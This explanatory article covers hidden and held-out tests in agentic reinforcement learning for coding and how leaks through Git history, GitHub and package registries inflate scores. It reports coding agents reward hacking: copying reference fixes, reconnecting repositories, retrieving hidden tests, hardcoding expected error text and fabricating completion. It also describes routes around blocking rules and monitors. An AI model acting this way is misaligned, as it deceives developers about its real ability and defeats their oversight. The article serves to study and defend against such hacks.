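# Held-out and hidden tests in agentic reinforcement learning, and how executable tests leak

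## How agents are trained and graded by running tests

Agentic reinforcement learning trains a language model by having it attempt whole tasks, taking many actions with tools such as a file editor and a command line, and rewarding it according to the result. Programming suits this method because a computer can run a program's tests and turn the results into a reward without a human judge. Developers measure what a trained model can do in much the same way. Both uses rely on the assumption that a passing test means a solved task. This assumption can fail because the tests may miss an error, the model may have seen the answer in its training data, or the agent may find the answer on the computer where it works. Developers therefore hide some tests from the agent and keep some tests, or whole environments, out of training.

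A language model only turns text into more text. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026), a study of how coding models obtain answers that they should work out themselves, describes the system around the model. A harness, which is ordinary fixed code, sends the model the task and a list of tools. When the model replies with a request to use a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the record and queries the model again. When a reply contains no tool request, the harness treats it as the final answer. The agent is the model and harness together. The environment consists of the task, files, software, network access and grading program that the agent works with. A rollout is one complete attempt, and a trajectory is the record of its actions and outputs.

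### From a bug fix to an environment

Builders of these environments usually start from a bug that a person has already fixed. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, a user reports a bug in an *issue* and a developer proposes a fix in a *pull request*. Once the project accepts the fix, its repository (the files and their recorded history) contains the code before and after the fix, and often new tests the developer wrote to show that the bug is gone.

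*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned such records into a benchmark, and later training environments follow the same pattern. It started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories and kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed the test files. For each, the researchers went back to the base commit (the saved state of the project before the fix), added the new tests and ran them twice, once without the rest of the developer's change and once with it. They kept a candidate only if the software installed and ran without errors and at least one test failed on the first run and passed on the second. That left 2,294 tasks.

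The agent receives the repository at the base commit and the text of the issue, but not the developer's change, which is called the reference fix. On average, the issue is 195 words long and the codebase has about 438,000 lines. *Fail-to-pass* tests fail at the base commit and pass after the reference fix, so they check that the reported fault is gone. In SWE-bench, 60% of tasks have only one such test. *Pass-to-pass* tests pass both before and after the fix, so they check that existing features still work. The median task has 51 of them.

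The two runs show that the tests agree with one known correct solution, but not that they reject wrong ones. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Xiaomi on a family of models it trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, adds a check for stability. Both groups of tests must give the expected results, before and after the reference fix, over eight reruns, because a test that passes only some of the time would make the reward partly random.

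The verifier is the program that runs the tests and converts the outcome into a score. *SWE-Master* (2026) states the common rule that the reward r is 1 if the agent's patch passes every test in both groups and 0 otherwise. *CodeLift* (2026) calls this all-or-nothing reward a standard recipe but notes that a nearly right patch earns no more than a useless one.

Xiaomi's training compares the rewards from the model's sixteen attempts at each task. The update makes actions in the more successful attempts more likely and actions in the less successful ones less likely. When all sixteen pass or all sixteen fail, there is nothing to compare, and the procedure discards the group. If the reward is only pass or fail, the update does not depend on how an attempt passed.

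### One task from the first action to the reward

Suppose a small Python library converts written durations into seconds, so that "5min" gives 300. A user reports in an issue that "5 min", with a space, causes an error. The developer changes the library to remove all spaces before reading the text, and adds two tests that require "5 min" to give 300 and "2 h" to give 7,200. Forty older tests cover the rest of the library, and one of them requires "1h30min" to give 5,400. The environment's builder resets the repository to the commit before the fix, keeps the forty older tests and withholds the two new ones.

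The agent lists the files, opens the code that reads durations, and runs a short script on "5 min", which gives the error that the user described. It runs the forty older tests, which all pass because none of them covers durations with spaces. Then it edits the code so that it removes the first space from the text, runs its script again, gets 300, reruns the older tests and submits. The verifier copies the two new tests into the repository and runs all 42. They all pass, so the reward is 1.

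The patch is wrong. Given "1 h 30 min", it removes only one of the three spaces and produces the old error. It passes without any cheating by the agent, because both new tests happen to use inputs with a single space. A wrong solution that the tests accept is a false pass, and training rewards it exactly as it would reward the developer's own fix.

A reward proportional to the share of tests passed would not fix this, and it would give 0.95 to an agent that changed nothing, because 40 of the 42 tests already pass. *CodeLift* rejects the plain pass rate for similar reasons and gives more weight to the tests that few patches pass. This weighting makes the results of the existing tests more informative, but it cannot supply the missing test with two units and three spaces.

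### The precursor: automated program repair

Researchers encountered false passes well before anyone trained language models this way. Around 2015, researchers in automated program repair built tools that tried many small edits to a faulty program and ran the tests on each version. One prominent tool, GenProg, made random edits, scored each edited program by the tests it passed, recombined the better ones, and stopped when one passed every test or time ran out. Its developers had reported repairing 55 of 105 defects in C programs.

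Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, found that GenProg had produced a correct patch for only 2 of the 105 bugs. Some of the tests checked only that the program returned the exit code for success and ignored what it printed. Even among the 110 GenProg patches that gave the right output on every test input, 104 amounted to deleting functionality from the program. Qi and colleagues then repaired the test scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and reran GenProg on the bugs it had not fixed correctly. It produced no patches.

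In the same year Smith, Barr and colleagues measured the gap directly in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* They took 998 faulty versions of six short programs that students had written as homework. Each program had two independent sets of tests. The instructor wrote one from the assignment, and a tool generated most of the other to exercise every branch of a model solution. They gave the repair tools one set and graded the patches on the other. The median GenProg patch passed all the tests used to build it and 75% of the independent ones. The researchers called this *overfitting*, the machine learning term for when a model fits its training data but does worse on new data.

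The instructor's versions of those programs were at most 24 lines long, so the 75% may not apply to large projects. But the problem persisted with better tools. *High-Quality Automated Program Repair* (2021) evaluated four of them and found that, depending on the tool, only 13.8% to 41.6% of patches passed every test in an independent set.

### Visible, hidden and held-out tests

*Visible* tests are those the agent may read or run while it works, such as the duration library's forty older tests. *Hidden* tests are those it cannot read while it works, such as the two new ones. *Held-out* tests are those whose outcomes nobody uses to train the model, or to choose between versions of the model or of its solution, so a hidden test is not held out if developers use its outcome for training.

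The two new tests in the example are hidden but not held out. The agent never reads them, but they are still training data because their results set the reward used to update the model. Over many rollouts, these updates make the model more likely to produce whatever passes the tests.

Smith and colleagues found that the students in the homework experiment also wrote programs that overfit to the tests, although they never saw them. The students submitted their programs to a grading system that showed them only how many tests it had run and how many had passed. They could resubmit as often as they liked before the deadline, and their mark rose with the number of tests passed. The resulting programs often failed independent tests.

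*ExecCritic* (2026) describes a training method that uses a hidden test for feedback as well as reward. The agent never sees the source of one chosen test, but it sees the result of running it and has up to five rounds to revise its patch in response. A valid final patch earns 0.1 if it fails the chosen test, 0.2 if it passes that test but fails the full test set, 1.0 if it passes both after revision, and 1.5 if it passes both on the first attempt. After this training, neither the chosen test nor the full set can serve as held-out evidence about the training tasks.

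In *CoHARL* (2026), the harness changes during training along with the model, so a proposed edit to the harness code could copy the hidden tests into the text that the agent reads. The developers disabled that access and screened proposed edits. In one separate search, the screen rejected all six proposals for attempting to restore the access. Training still used the reward from running the tests.

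A test also stops being held out if a team uses it to choose between versions of a model, for example by running ten versions on it and keeping the best.

How much a held-out test can prove depends on how different it is from what the agent trained on. The most similar kind is another test for the same task. For example, a test that requires "1 h 30 min" to return 5,400 would expose the false pass above, as long as its result was never used in the reward, but it would reveal little about other repairs.

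Other held-out tasks differ more from the training tasks. For training, Jimenez and colleagues gathered 19,000 issues with their fixes from 37 repositories, none of which were among the 12 in the benchmark. A model fine-tuned on that collection therefore could not benefit from seeing the benchmark's projects in it. Separate tasks may still share tools, layout and grading style with the training set.

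Other environments and harnesses remove those common features as well. *MiMo-V2.6* argues that training in a single harness may tie the way a model works to that harness's details. Xiaomi therefore trained its models in many small harness variants, expecting them to be used in unfamiliar harnesses. Testing in an unfamiliar environment or harness shows whether the skill carries over, but a poor score is harder to interpret, because an agent that understands the bug can still fail if it doesn't know how to use the tools.

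### Reward hacking and the two kinds of leak

Reward hacking means earning reward without accomplishing the intended task. Gui lists several known forms: an agent can alter or delete the tests, write code that recognises the test inputs, or exit the program early with a success signal. Exiting early would have passed the tests that Qi and colleagues criticised. Training can quickly reinforce any of these behaviours, just as it would a real solution. In an early pilot for *CoHARL*, with a reward that combined test results and a judge's verdict, fabricated completion rose from 31% to 78% within ten training steps.

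An agent can also submit a correct fix that it remembered or found, rather than one it derived from the code and the bug report.

Static contamination occurs when test questions or answers enter a model's training data, so that the model has the answer before the run begins. The usual check is to search the training data for long passages of the test. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) used this check to compare the training set of a guardrail model, which screens agents' plans for risk, with the text of two agent benchmarks. Short sequences of words overlapped, as they would in any two English texts, but no ten-word sequence appeared in both. This kind of search finds only verbatim copies and requires access to the training data. Outsiders have to probe the model for signs that it memorized the test, and *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems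 that do scientific work, describes those probes as noisy and contested. Another check is to compare scores on older and newer tasks. Given the files that needed editing, Claude 2 solved 4.87% of the SWE-bench tasks from before 2023 and 4.23% of the later ones. The difference is small, but with scores this low the comparison could hardly have revealed much.

Run-time leakage occurs when the agent obtains the answer or the tests from its environment or the network during an attempt. It can occur even when the training data is clean, so searching that data won't detect it. Builders usually copy a project with its whole history and then reset the files to the base commit. If they are careless, later commits, including the fix, remain in the copy, as happened with SWE-bench. *MiMo-V2.6* also describes leaks through files left over from building the project with the reference fix applied, and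 through newer releases of the same software that the agent can reach over the network. *Autonomous Research Agents* calls it "search-time contamination" when the agent retrieves an answer from the live web, and notes that this inflates scores even on benchmarks that were clean when built. The remedy is a sealed run, from which the builders have removed later history and open network access.

Gui counts recall from training as honest work and deliberately retrieving a fix as reward hacking. Either can inflate a benchmark score, so the distinction matters less there than in training, where a run-time leak rewards the agent for looking for answers.

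### Four safeguards

Developers have four main safeguards against these failures, including held-out environments and hidden adversarial tests. Held-out environments are meant to catch skill that depends on the training set-up, as when a model does well in a familiar harness and badly in a new one. Hidden adversarial tests, written to break plausible but wrong solutions, are meant to catch false passes and code that fits only the known tests. These tests offer independent evidence only while their results are not used in the reward.

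Contamination checks search the training data for static leaks, but detecting run-time leakage requires inspecting the environment before the run and the trajectory after it. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), which describes a model for command-line work, cleans the history and files in advance, restricts access to outside resources and sensitive files during the rollout, and afterwards examines commands, outputs and patches using fixed rules and a language model as judge. Its blocking rules are based on hacks already observed, so a new kind of hack may get past them until an audit finds it.

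Periodic human audits, in which people read the tests and the trajectories, catch what automatic checks miss or misjudge. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on which language models build and improve agents, ran a detector over the files, model calls and event logs from seven tasks, looking for strings that might indicate a leak. The detector was deliberately set to over-report, and it raised 348 alarms. Human reviewers examined them in context and found no real leaks. For example, the detector had flagged the phrase "ground truth" where agents were using it for test cases they had made up themselves.

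## A training run that found the fixes in the repository history

In May 2026 Poolside, a company that trains language models for programming, published *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026). The post describes a reinforcement learning run in which the benchmark score of Poolside's model Laguna M.1 rose because the answers were still on the computer where the agent worked. Over one weekend, its score on SWE-Bench Pro rose by 20% to about 64%. Scale AI built this benchmark from real GitHub issues, in the same way as SWE-bench. The new score would have put Laguna M.1 at the top of the public leaderboard, ahead of much bigger models. The post does not specify whether the 20% is in percentage points, so the earlier score was either about 44% or about 53%.

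Scores on other benchmarks did not rise with it. A model that had become much better at repairing software should have improved elsewhere too, so the team suspected reward hacking and looked for the cause in the environment. Each task starts from an *image*, a stored copy of a complete file system that gives every attempt the same starting point. The SWE-Bench Pro images contained each project as it stood before the fix, but also the later commits up to the day someone copied the repository, including the reference fix.

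In one trajectory, the agent was working on a task on Ansible, a tool for administering computers. It wrote that it would look through the history for a reference implementation. It then searched the commits for a function's name, found a recent commit that dealt with the same fault, and displayed the developer's whole change. The agent did not try to hide this, and in its messages it treated the discovery as ordinary research.

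The comparison with other benchmarks was useful only because those benchmarks did not leak in the same way. Adams and colleagues later found the same fault in Multi-SWE-bench and in the code that builds the images for SWE-PolyBench, two benchmarks that cover several programming languages. If Poolside had compared SWE-Bench Pro with one of these, both scores might have risen, and the rise might have looked like real progress.

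The post also doesn't specify whether the fault was in the training images or only in the benchmark images, and the abrupt rise is consistent with either. If the training images had it, training directly rewarded the agent for reading the later history. If they didn't, training may have made the agent explore its environment more thoroughly, so that it found the fixes when Poolside tested it.

### Why resetting a repository keeps the later commits

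Git, the program that records a project's history, stores each commit as a snapshot with an identifier and a link to the commit before it. It keeps the snapshots in a hidden folder next to the project's ordinary files. A *branch* is a named line of development, and a *tag* is a label that usually marks a release. As *On omitting commits and committing omissions* explains, Git implements both as small reference files that contain only a commit's identifier.

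Resetting a repository writes an older commit's identifier into the branch's file and restores the project's files to match, without deleting any commits. After the reset, the duration library from the earlier example fails on "5 min" again, but the commit with the developer's fix is still on the disk.

A tag for a later release still points to a commit made after the reset point. Git can follow the links back from that commit, so a single tag can expose every fix in the release. A commit that no branch or tag leads to is *dangling*. Git leaves it out of ordinary listings but keeps it until a clean-up removes it, and Git has tools for recovering it.

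A proper repair therefore deletes every reference to the later history, then deletes the commits that nothing refers to anymore. The earlier history can stay. Human developers use it to see when and why a line of code changed, and an agent can reasonably do the same.

### From the first warning to the repair of SWE-bench

Epoch AI, a research institute that runs AI benchmarks, described this weakness in July 2025, when it published a more compact set of SWE-bench images. The benchmark's own scripts copied a project with its full history, reset it to the old commit, and removed only the link to the server it came from. In one Django task, the history took up 291 of the 330 megabytes specific to that task. Epoch AI warned that a model might still reach the fix through a tag or a dangling commit. It thought this was unlikely to be a problem with the models of the time but possible with future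 ones. It kept the later history in its own images so that they would match the originals exactly.

Evidence that agents were already doing this appeared the same year in issue 465 on SWE-bench's GitHub page. In one case, an agent working on version 5.2.4 of pytest, a Python testing tool, noted that later versions had fixed the bug and decided to apply the same fix. The maintainers replied that they had written code to hide the later history and had wrongly believed it was sufficient. They said they had read many trajectories without noticing the problem, and that only recent models seemed to exploit it, perhaps because they had learned reward hacking in training.

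It is hard to tell how much this affected published scores. The maintainers estimated that it affected a tiny fraction of runs by a tiny fraction of agents, but they had made only a quick preliminary search and had no automatic method for checking old trajectories. Their estimate may well be right, but a quick search could have missed less obvious cases.

The maintainers released new SWE-bench images without the later commits, which fixed the leak for anyone who downloaded them. Other benchmarks had been built in a similar way and needed their own fixes. A user reported the leak in SWE-Bench Pro in 2025, but Poolside still ran into it in 2026. SWE-PolyBench's published images did not have the leak, but rebuilding them with the benchmark's code would bring it back. SWE-bench Multilingual had removed other branches but left tags that might lead to a solution.

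Poolside removed the history outside the current branch from its own images. It also submitted corrections to SWE-Bench Pro and Multi-SWE-bench, and to the versions of both that run in Harbor, an evaluation harness.

### The public repository and the rest of the web

Cleaning an image has no effect on the public copies of a project. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* warns that commits removed from a repository's history may still be accessible in other people's copies, in cached pages on GitHub, and through pull requests that refer to them. A benchmark's reference fixes also remain public, and nobody wants to remove them because users of the software need them.

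After Poolside cleaned its images, it found agents looking for the project on GitHub. In one Django task, the agent tried to download the public repository and search its history for a term related to the bug. Poolside then tried blocking GitHub's address. This worked well for benchmarks in the SWE-bench family, whose tasks come directly from public repositories, but the verifier and the software that sets up the agent both needed GitHub to install other packages. Agents also had good reasons to read the source code of libraries that a project depends on.

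When GitHub was blocked, agents searched web archives, Bitbucket (another code-hosting site) and package registries, Adams and colleagues found. Developers install released software from these public registries, including versions that already contain the fix. In one task on astropy, a Python library for astronomy, the agent tried to download a released version to read the function it was supposed to repair.

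The two attempts Poolside shows, on Django and astropy, both ended in errors, and Poolside acknowledges that not every such search succeeded. It gives no success rate, so its examples show what agents try but give little evidence of how much scores depend on these searches. Cursor's later measurements, covered in the next section, suggest that online copies of fixes can matter more than local history. Cursor found that the model it studied looked up fixes on the web far more often than it searched the stored commits.

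Some searches are also hard to classify. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a benchmark of command-line tasks that do not come directly from public repositories. In one task, the agent has to work out how to produce an image by path tracing, a method of simulating light. The agent searched for similar problems and found a small program on its author's website that had inspired the task but was not a copy of the solution. Poolside declined to dismiss this as cheating, because relating a new problem to a solved one is an important part of software engineering. In another task, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had to extract the moves of a text adventure game from a video, and it searched a website about fast playthroughs for the list. This looks more like a search for the answer, although both agents used the same tool.

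Poolside rejected a complete network block partly because many benchmarks need the network to download files or use online services. The game task, for example, requires a video from YouTube. The other reason was that developers want agents to search the web, so a test without web search would measure something different from ordinary use.

These reasons apply less to repairing bugs in a fixed repository, where the builder can install everything the project needs in advance. Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks checked by people, without network access and with the later history removed (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*). He, Zhang and colleagues applied a similar policy in training after agents had obtained source code through Git history, GitHub, the Python package installer and Python's networking functions (*Agent Lightning v1.0*, 2026). The researchers hid the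 history and allowed connections only to listed services, and their trained model's score on SWE-bench Verified still rose from 41.8% to 56.4%.

A sealed run is therefore practical for tasks of this kind, though it doesn't test web research. A developer who wants to measure both code repair and search can test them separately. If one test includes both, the developer can't tell from a high score alone whether the agent repaired the code itself or found the fix by searching.

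Poolside wanted to keep the network open, so it tried to change the agent's behaviour by adding an instruction to each SWE-Bench Pro task that prohibited using solutions from the internet or other parts of the Git history. The instruction reduced reward hacking, but did not end it, in a saved version of the model that was especially prone to it. Adams and colleagues do not report the size of the reduction. They argue that the instruction is useful even if some agents ignore it, because it makes clear what counts as cheating and makes it fair to penalize.

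A developer has to detect the behaviour before penalising it. Poolside is building language-model judges that examine trajectories for known kinds of hack, and early versions were good at flagging specific ones. The team had not yet decided whether a judge should flag every attempt or only those that succeed. Only successful attempts inflate benchmark scores, but a failed attempt in training is still a warning, since the same search may succeed on another task. Judges, like fixed rules, can miss new kinds of hack, so Poolside also continues to review samples of trajectories and has started to log agents' network requests.

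### How training amplifies a rare shortcut

A leak can be much worse in reinforcement learning than in a single test, because successful attempts change the model. Group relative policy optimization, a common form of the group comparison described earlier, updates the model based on each attempt's *advantage*, its reward minus the group's average.

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a hard task. Fifteen try to repair the code and fail, and one copies the reference fix from the repository history and passes. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the average reward is 1/16, or 0.0625. The successful attempt has an advantage of 1 − 0.0625, or about 0.94, and each failed attempt has an advantage of about −0.06.

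Some versions of the method also divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which here is the square root of 0.0625 × 0.9375, or about 0.242. The advantages then become 3.87 for the success and −0.26 for each failure. With or without this division, the update pushes the successful attempt up 15 times as strongly as it pushes any one failure down.

| Passing attempts out of 16 | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure | Pass, after division | Failure, after division |
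|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.94 | −0.06 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 15 | 0.06 | −0.94 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 0 or 16 | no signal | no signal | no signal | no signal |

The same shortcut gets a much smaller advantage on an easy task. If 12 of the 16 attempts pass, including one that copied the fix, the copy's advantage is only 0.25, the same as an honest solution's. Training therefore reinforces copying most strongly on tasks that the model cannot yet solve honestly. All 16 attempts at such a task might fail without the shortcut, and the model would learn nothing from them, whereas a copied fix that passes produces a large update in favour of copying.

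As copying spreads, training penalizes failed honest attempts more heavily. Suppose 15 of the 16 attempts now copy the fix and pass, while the other works on the code and fails. The honest attempt receives an advantage of −0.94. Once all 16 copy the fix, their rewards are equal, so the task no longer changes the model and does nothing to discourage copying.

The advantage applies to the whole attempt, which may contain dozens of actions, so training reinforces everything the agent did in that attempt and does not single out the search of the history. But over many groups, actions that regularly accompany success are reinforced more than those that appear equally often in successes and failures. An advantage of 0.94 does not mean that copying becomes 94% more likely, because how quickly the habit grows also depends on the size of each update and on other settings.

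Large-scale training is also likely to find leaks that a developer could easily miss when trying a few tasks by hand. With 25,000 rollouts per training step, about the scale reported in *MiMo-V2.6*, a shortcut that the model finds once in 1,000 rollouts appears about 25 times per step. If the rollouts are in groups of 16, those 25 would usually fall in different groups, and many could be the only success in their group. With 256 rollouts per step, the same shortcut would appear about once every four steps.

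Reward favoured such attempts in an early run reported in *MACO-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study of training one model on several kinds of task. On a set of feature-writing tasks, agents exploited leaked reference code in 12.33% of all trajectories, but in 42.84% of those that earned a reward. Some of this code came from leftover build files, packaged copies and software caches, so deleting later commits would not have removed all of it.

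### Xiaomi's count of attempts to read the history

In an experiment described in its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), Xiaomi used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-32B, an openly available model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in images that still contained the later commits. The researchers searched the model's rollouts for keywords, including commands that list a project's complete history, and plotted how often these appeared as training went on. They concluded that the model tended to obtain rewards by looking at future commits.

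The experiment locates the leak in the training environment itself, which Poolside's account does not establish. However, its keyword count is a rough measure. It includes searches that find nothing useful, may include legitimate reading of earlier history, and misses any route that the keyword list does not cover. The count also does not show how many rewards depended on the later commits. A stricter experiment would train one copy of the model in leaking images and another in clean images, then test both in clean images.

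Xiaomi repaired its training images the way the SWE-bench maintainers had repaired theirs, and it used the maintainers' new images for evaluation. The report states that the team repeatedly confirmed that its model showed no reward hacking, but it does not describe the checks or give the number of trajectories examined. If the team used the same keywords, the result would show that the model had stopped looking in the local history, but it would be little evidence about whether the model used online copies.

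### Qwen's blocking rule and the evidence for it

Alibaba's Qwen team cleaned its training repositories, but a model still found fixes in the repository history during training. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model with 80 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time. The team trained several specialized models and combined their skills in this one. For the model specialized in software engineering, the team removed the links to the original server, the branches and the tags from the training repositories. These protections were standard after the leak in SWE-bench was discovered.

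Later in training, agents began trying new kinds of reward hacking: reconnecting the local repository to GitHub, or downloading the project's history separately. The team attributed this to the model's increasing ability and believed that nobody had reported the behaviour before. The timing also fits the arithmetic above, since after the easy route to the fix was closed, a rare attempt that found another route would still have received a large advantage.

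Like Poolside, the Qwen team kept network access on because agents needed it to set up software, read documentation and install packages. The team added a rule that checks each tool request before it runs. If the request contains both a link to a code repository and a word associated with network access, the harness blocks it and sends the agent a message naming the prohibited action.

The rule acts during the attempt, so it can block a known route before the agent gets the fix and earns a reward. But it checks the wording of a request, not what comes back. He and colleagues found in their own training runs that a package registry can supply the same source code without any link to a repository. A list of permitted network services, such as theirs, works without recognizing the wording of each new request, but someone still has to make sure that none of the permitted services carries the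 answer.

The Qwen team writes that manual inspection of trajectories confirmed that reward hacking had been "effectively eliminated". The report doesn't give the sample size, how the trajectories were selected, what counted as hacking, or the rates before and after the rule. The claim may be true of obvious attempts to reach GitHub, which an inspector could easily recognize, but it is much weaker for rare or unfamiliar hacks.

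If one trajectory in 1,000 contains a hack, a person who reads 100 random trajectories has about a 90% chance of seeing none. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, that person would need to read about 3,000, and would also have to recognize the hack when reading it. The average number of turns per attempt rose from 50 to 130 during Qwen's training with the blocker, so 3,000 trajectories from near the end of the run would contain about 390,000 turns.

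For the report's benchmark comparisons with other models, the team lists removing server links, branches and tags among its protections against hacking. It does not mention the blocking rule, even though agents had learned to get around those same removals during training.

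## How much of a benchmark score survives when the answers are removed

Poolside's examples show that agents look for published fixes, but not how much of a score depends on finding them. One way to measure this is to test a model on the same tasks in the usual environment and in sealed runs, and compare the scores. Cursor, which sells AI programming tools and trains its own coding model, published such a comparison in June 2026. Jain describes the comparison and an audit of individual attempts in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*.

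The audit covered 731 trajectories of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, run at the model's highest effort setting, Max. For each attempt, an auditing model received the problem statement and the full trajectory, but not the pass or fail result, and judged whether the agent had retrieved the known fix. It judged that 63% of the successful attempts had done so.

Most of these fixes came from the web. In 57% of trajectories, the agent found the accepted pull request or the corrected file online and copied the change almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from later commits stored with the project. These figures need not add up to 63%, because Jain reports them as shares of all trajectories, not just successful ones, and may count an attempt twice if it used both routes.

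A few agents found the tests as well. One came across an online copy of a benchmark that included the hidden tests and the reference fix. Another obtained the hidden test files and wrote the exact error text those tests checked for into its code.

An agent can also infer from its environment that a bug is old. In a SWE-bench Multilingual task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a data-processing tool, the agent tried to reproduce the bug with the machine's installed copy of jq. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent concluded that somebody had already fixed the bug and started looking for the solution.

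### Scores with the history and the web sealed off

Cursor reran the benchmarks with two isolation measures. Before the agent starts, the harness deletes the project's Git history and creates a new repository with a single commit. It restores the original history only for scoring, so that the tests run as usual. The second measure blocks network access by default, except through a proxy that only lets the agent install dependencies from listed package registries.

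| Model and effort setting | Benchmark | Standard score (%) | Sealed score (%) | Points lost | Share of score left |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | SWE-Bench Pro | 87.1 | 73.0 | 14.1 | 84% |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-Bench Pro | 74.7 | 54.0 | 20.7 | 72% |
| Opus 4.8 (max) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.16 | 82.03 | 9.1 | 90% |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.15 | 71.60 | 7.5 | 90% |
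| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.80 | 74.40 | 3.4 | 96% |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.33 | 76.06 | 0.3 | over 99% |

Composer 2.5 is Cursor's own model. Opus 4.6 also lost less than one point on SWE-Bench Pro.

These losses change how the models compare. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 at its highest setting led Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the standard environment but by only 6.0 in the sealed one, so about 60% of the apparent progress disappeared. Among the 18 combinations of model and effort setting that Jain lists for this benchmark, Composer 2.5 had the ninth-highest standard score and the lowest sealed score.

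### Copying an answer and needing it

Opus 4.8's score fell by only 14 points, even though 63% of its audited successes used a retrieved fix, probably because it could solve many of those tasks without the fix. If the audited attempts are the ones behind the 87.1% score, Opus 4.8 passed about 637 of the 731 tasks and retrieved the fix in about 401 of them. If it could not have solved any of those 401 without the fix, its sealed score would have been about 32%. It actually solved about 534 tasks in the sealed runs, a net loss of 103, or roughly a quarter of the 401.

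The relation is simple if sealing affects only the tasks on which the agent retrieved an answer:

points lost = share of attempts that retrieve × (pass rate on those tasks with the answer − pass rate without it)

For Opus 4.8, successful retrievals made up about 55% of all attempts. All of these passed by definition, and the fall in the score implies that the agent could have solved about 74% of the same tasks without copying the answer. That corresponds to a loss of 0.55 × 0.26, or about 14 points.

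An audit therefore measures how often an agent copies. A developer who wants to know what the model can do needs a sealed rerun, which shows how much the score depends on copying. The audit matters more in training, because a copied fix earns the full reward even if the agent could have written one itself.

Jain does not report the audit's margin of error. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, includes rules for judging whether an attempt was a hack. According to these rules, false positives most often come from mistaking earlier commits for later ones. This mistake could affect the 9% of trajectories that Cursor's audit classified as using the commit history, but not the much larger number that used the web.

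### What else could explain the drop

Part of the drop may come from losing legitimate help, because Cursor's sealed environment has no earlier commits or online documentation. *BeyondSWE* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks that go beyond fixing bugs in one repository, removes only the later commits.

Opus 4.6 lost the same history and documentation and its score barely changed, which suggests that this help was worth little. But a newer model may make better use of it. A run that kept the earlier history and a saved copy of the documentation, while still withholding the fix, would separate the two effects, but Jain doesn't report one.

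An agent's score in a sealed environment may also understate what it can do, because searching for the answer leaves less time to fix the bug. Gui found that nearly every model he tested still tried to recover the answer in an environment where it could not leak.

Other leaks would raise the sealed score. Jain calls the network restriction best-effort, and it still allows access to package registries, where agents at Poolside had looked for fixes.

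The size of the drop also depends on the prompt. Jain notes that the model attempted to hack more often when Cursor told it to keep working without stopping, so a developer who uses a different prompt could find a larger or smaller drop with the same model and tasks.

Some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance. SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks, and for a model that solves about 80% of them, the difference between two separate runs has a standard error of about 3 points. GPT-5.5 at medium effort lost 1.1 points, which is too small to distinguish from no loss with a single pair of runs. The losses of 14.1 and 20.7 points on the 731 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro are much too large to be explained by chance.

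Cursor also has a commercial interest in the subject. It had no obvious reason to exaggerate its own model's loss, which was the largest in the study, but Jain recommends benchmarks built from private code and gives Cursor's CursorBench as an example. Private code makes a published fix harder to find, though it also makes the benchmark harder for outsiders to check.

Anthropic's announcement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8*, gave its model 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, which is lower than even Cursor's sealed score. Cursor's result therefore doesn't show that Anthropic overstated the model's ability by 14 points. Scores from different harnesses are hard to compare, and subtracting the leak one developer measured doesn't correct another developer's score.

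### Other measurements on code

The benchmark's maintainers report a similar pattern in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026). An unnamed frontier model copied reference fixes verbatim from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. When the maintainers blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. It lost 32% of its copied successes, compared with about 26% in the estimate for Opus 4.8 above.

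Some of the 114 lost successes might have failed on a second attempt anyway, because agents don't solve exactly the same tasks every time. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a separate repair of the benchmark, helps show how much this matters. It blocks code-hosting sites and hides files that reveal the tests. According to Dan and colleagues, 186 of one model's passes became failures after the leaks were blocked, and only 15 failures became passes. If chance were the only cause, the two numbers would be about equal. The net loss is 171 tasks, which would be about 23 points if the comparison covered all 731 public tasks.

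*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for comparing agent harnesses, isolates the effect of repository history by testing eight models on SWE-bench Multilingual before and after removing the later commits. No model scored higher afterwards. Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. Each score came from a single run, so the individual losses are uncertain. But if the removal had made no difference, the chance of all eight scores falling would be about 1 in 256, ignoring ties.

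In Cursor's study, Opus 4.7 lost only 1.6 to 5.1 points on the same benchmark, depending on the effort setting, even though Cursor also restricted web access. The harnesses and prompts differed, which is another reason not to treat any one gap as a fixed property of a model.

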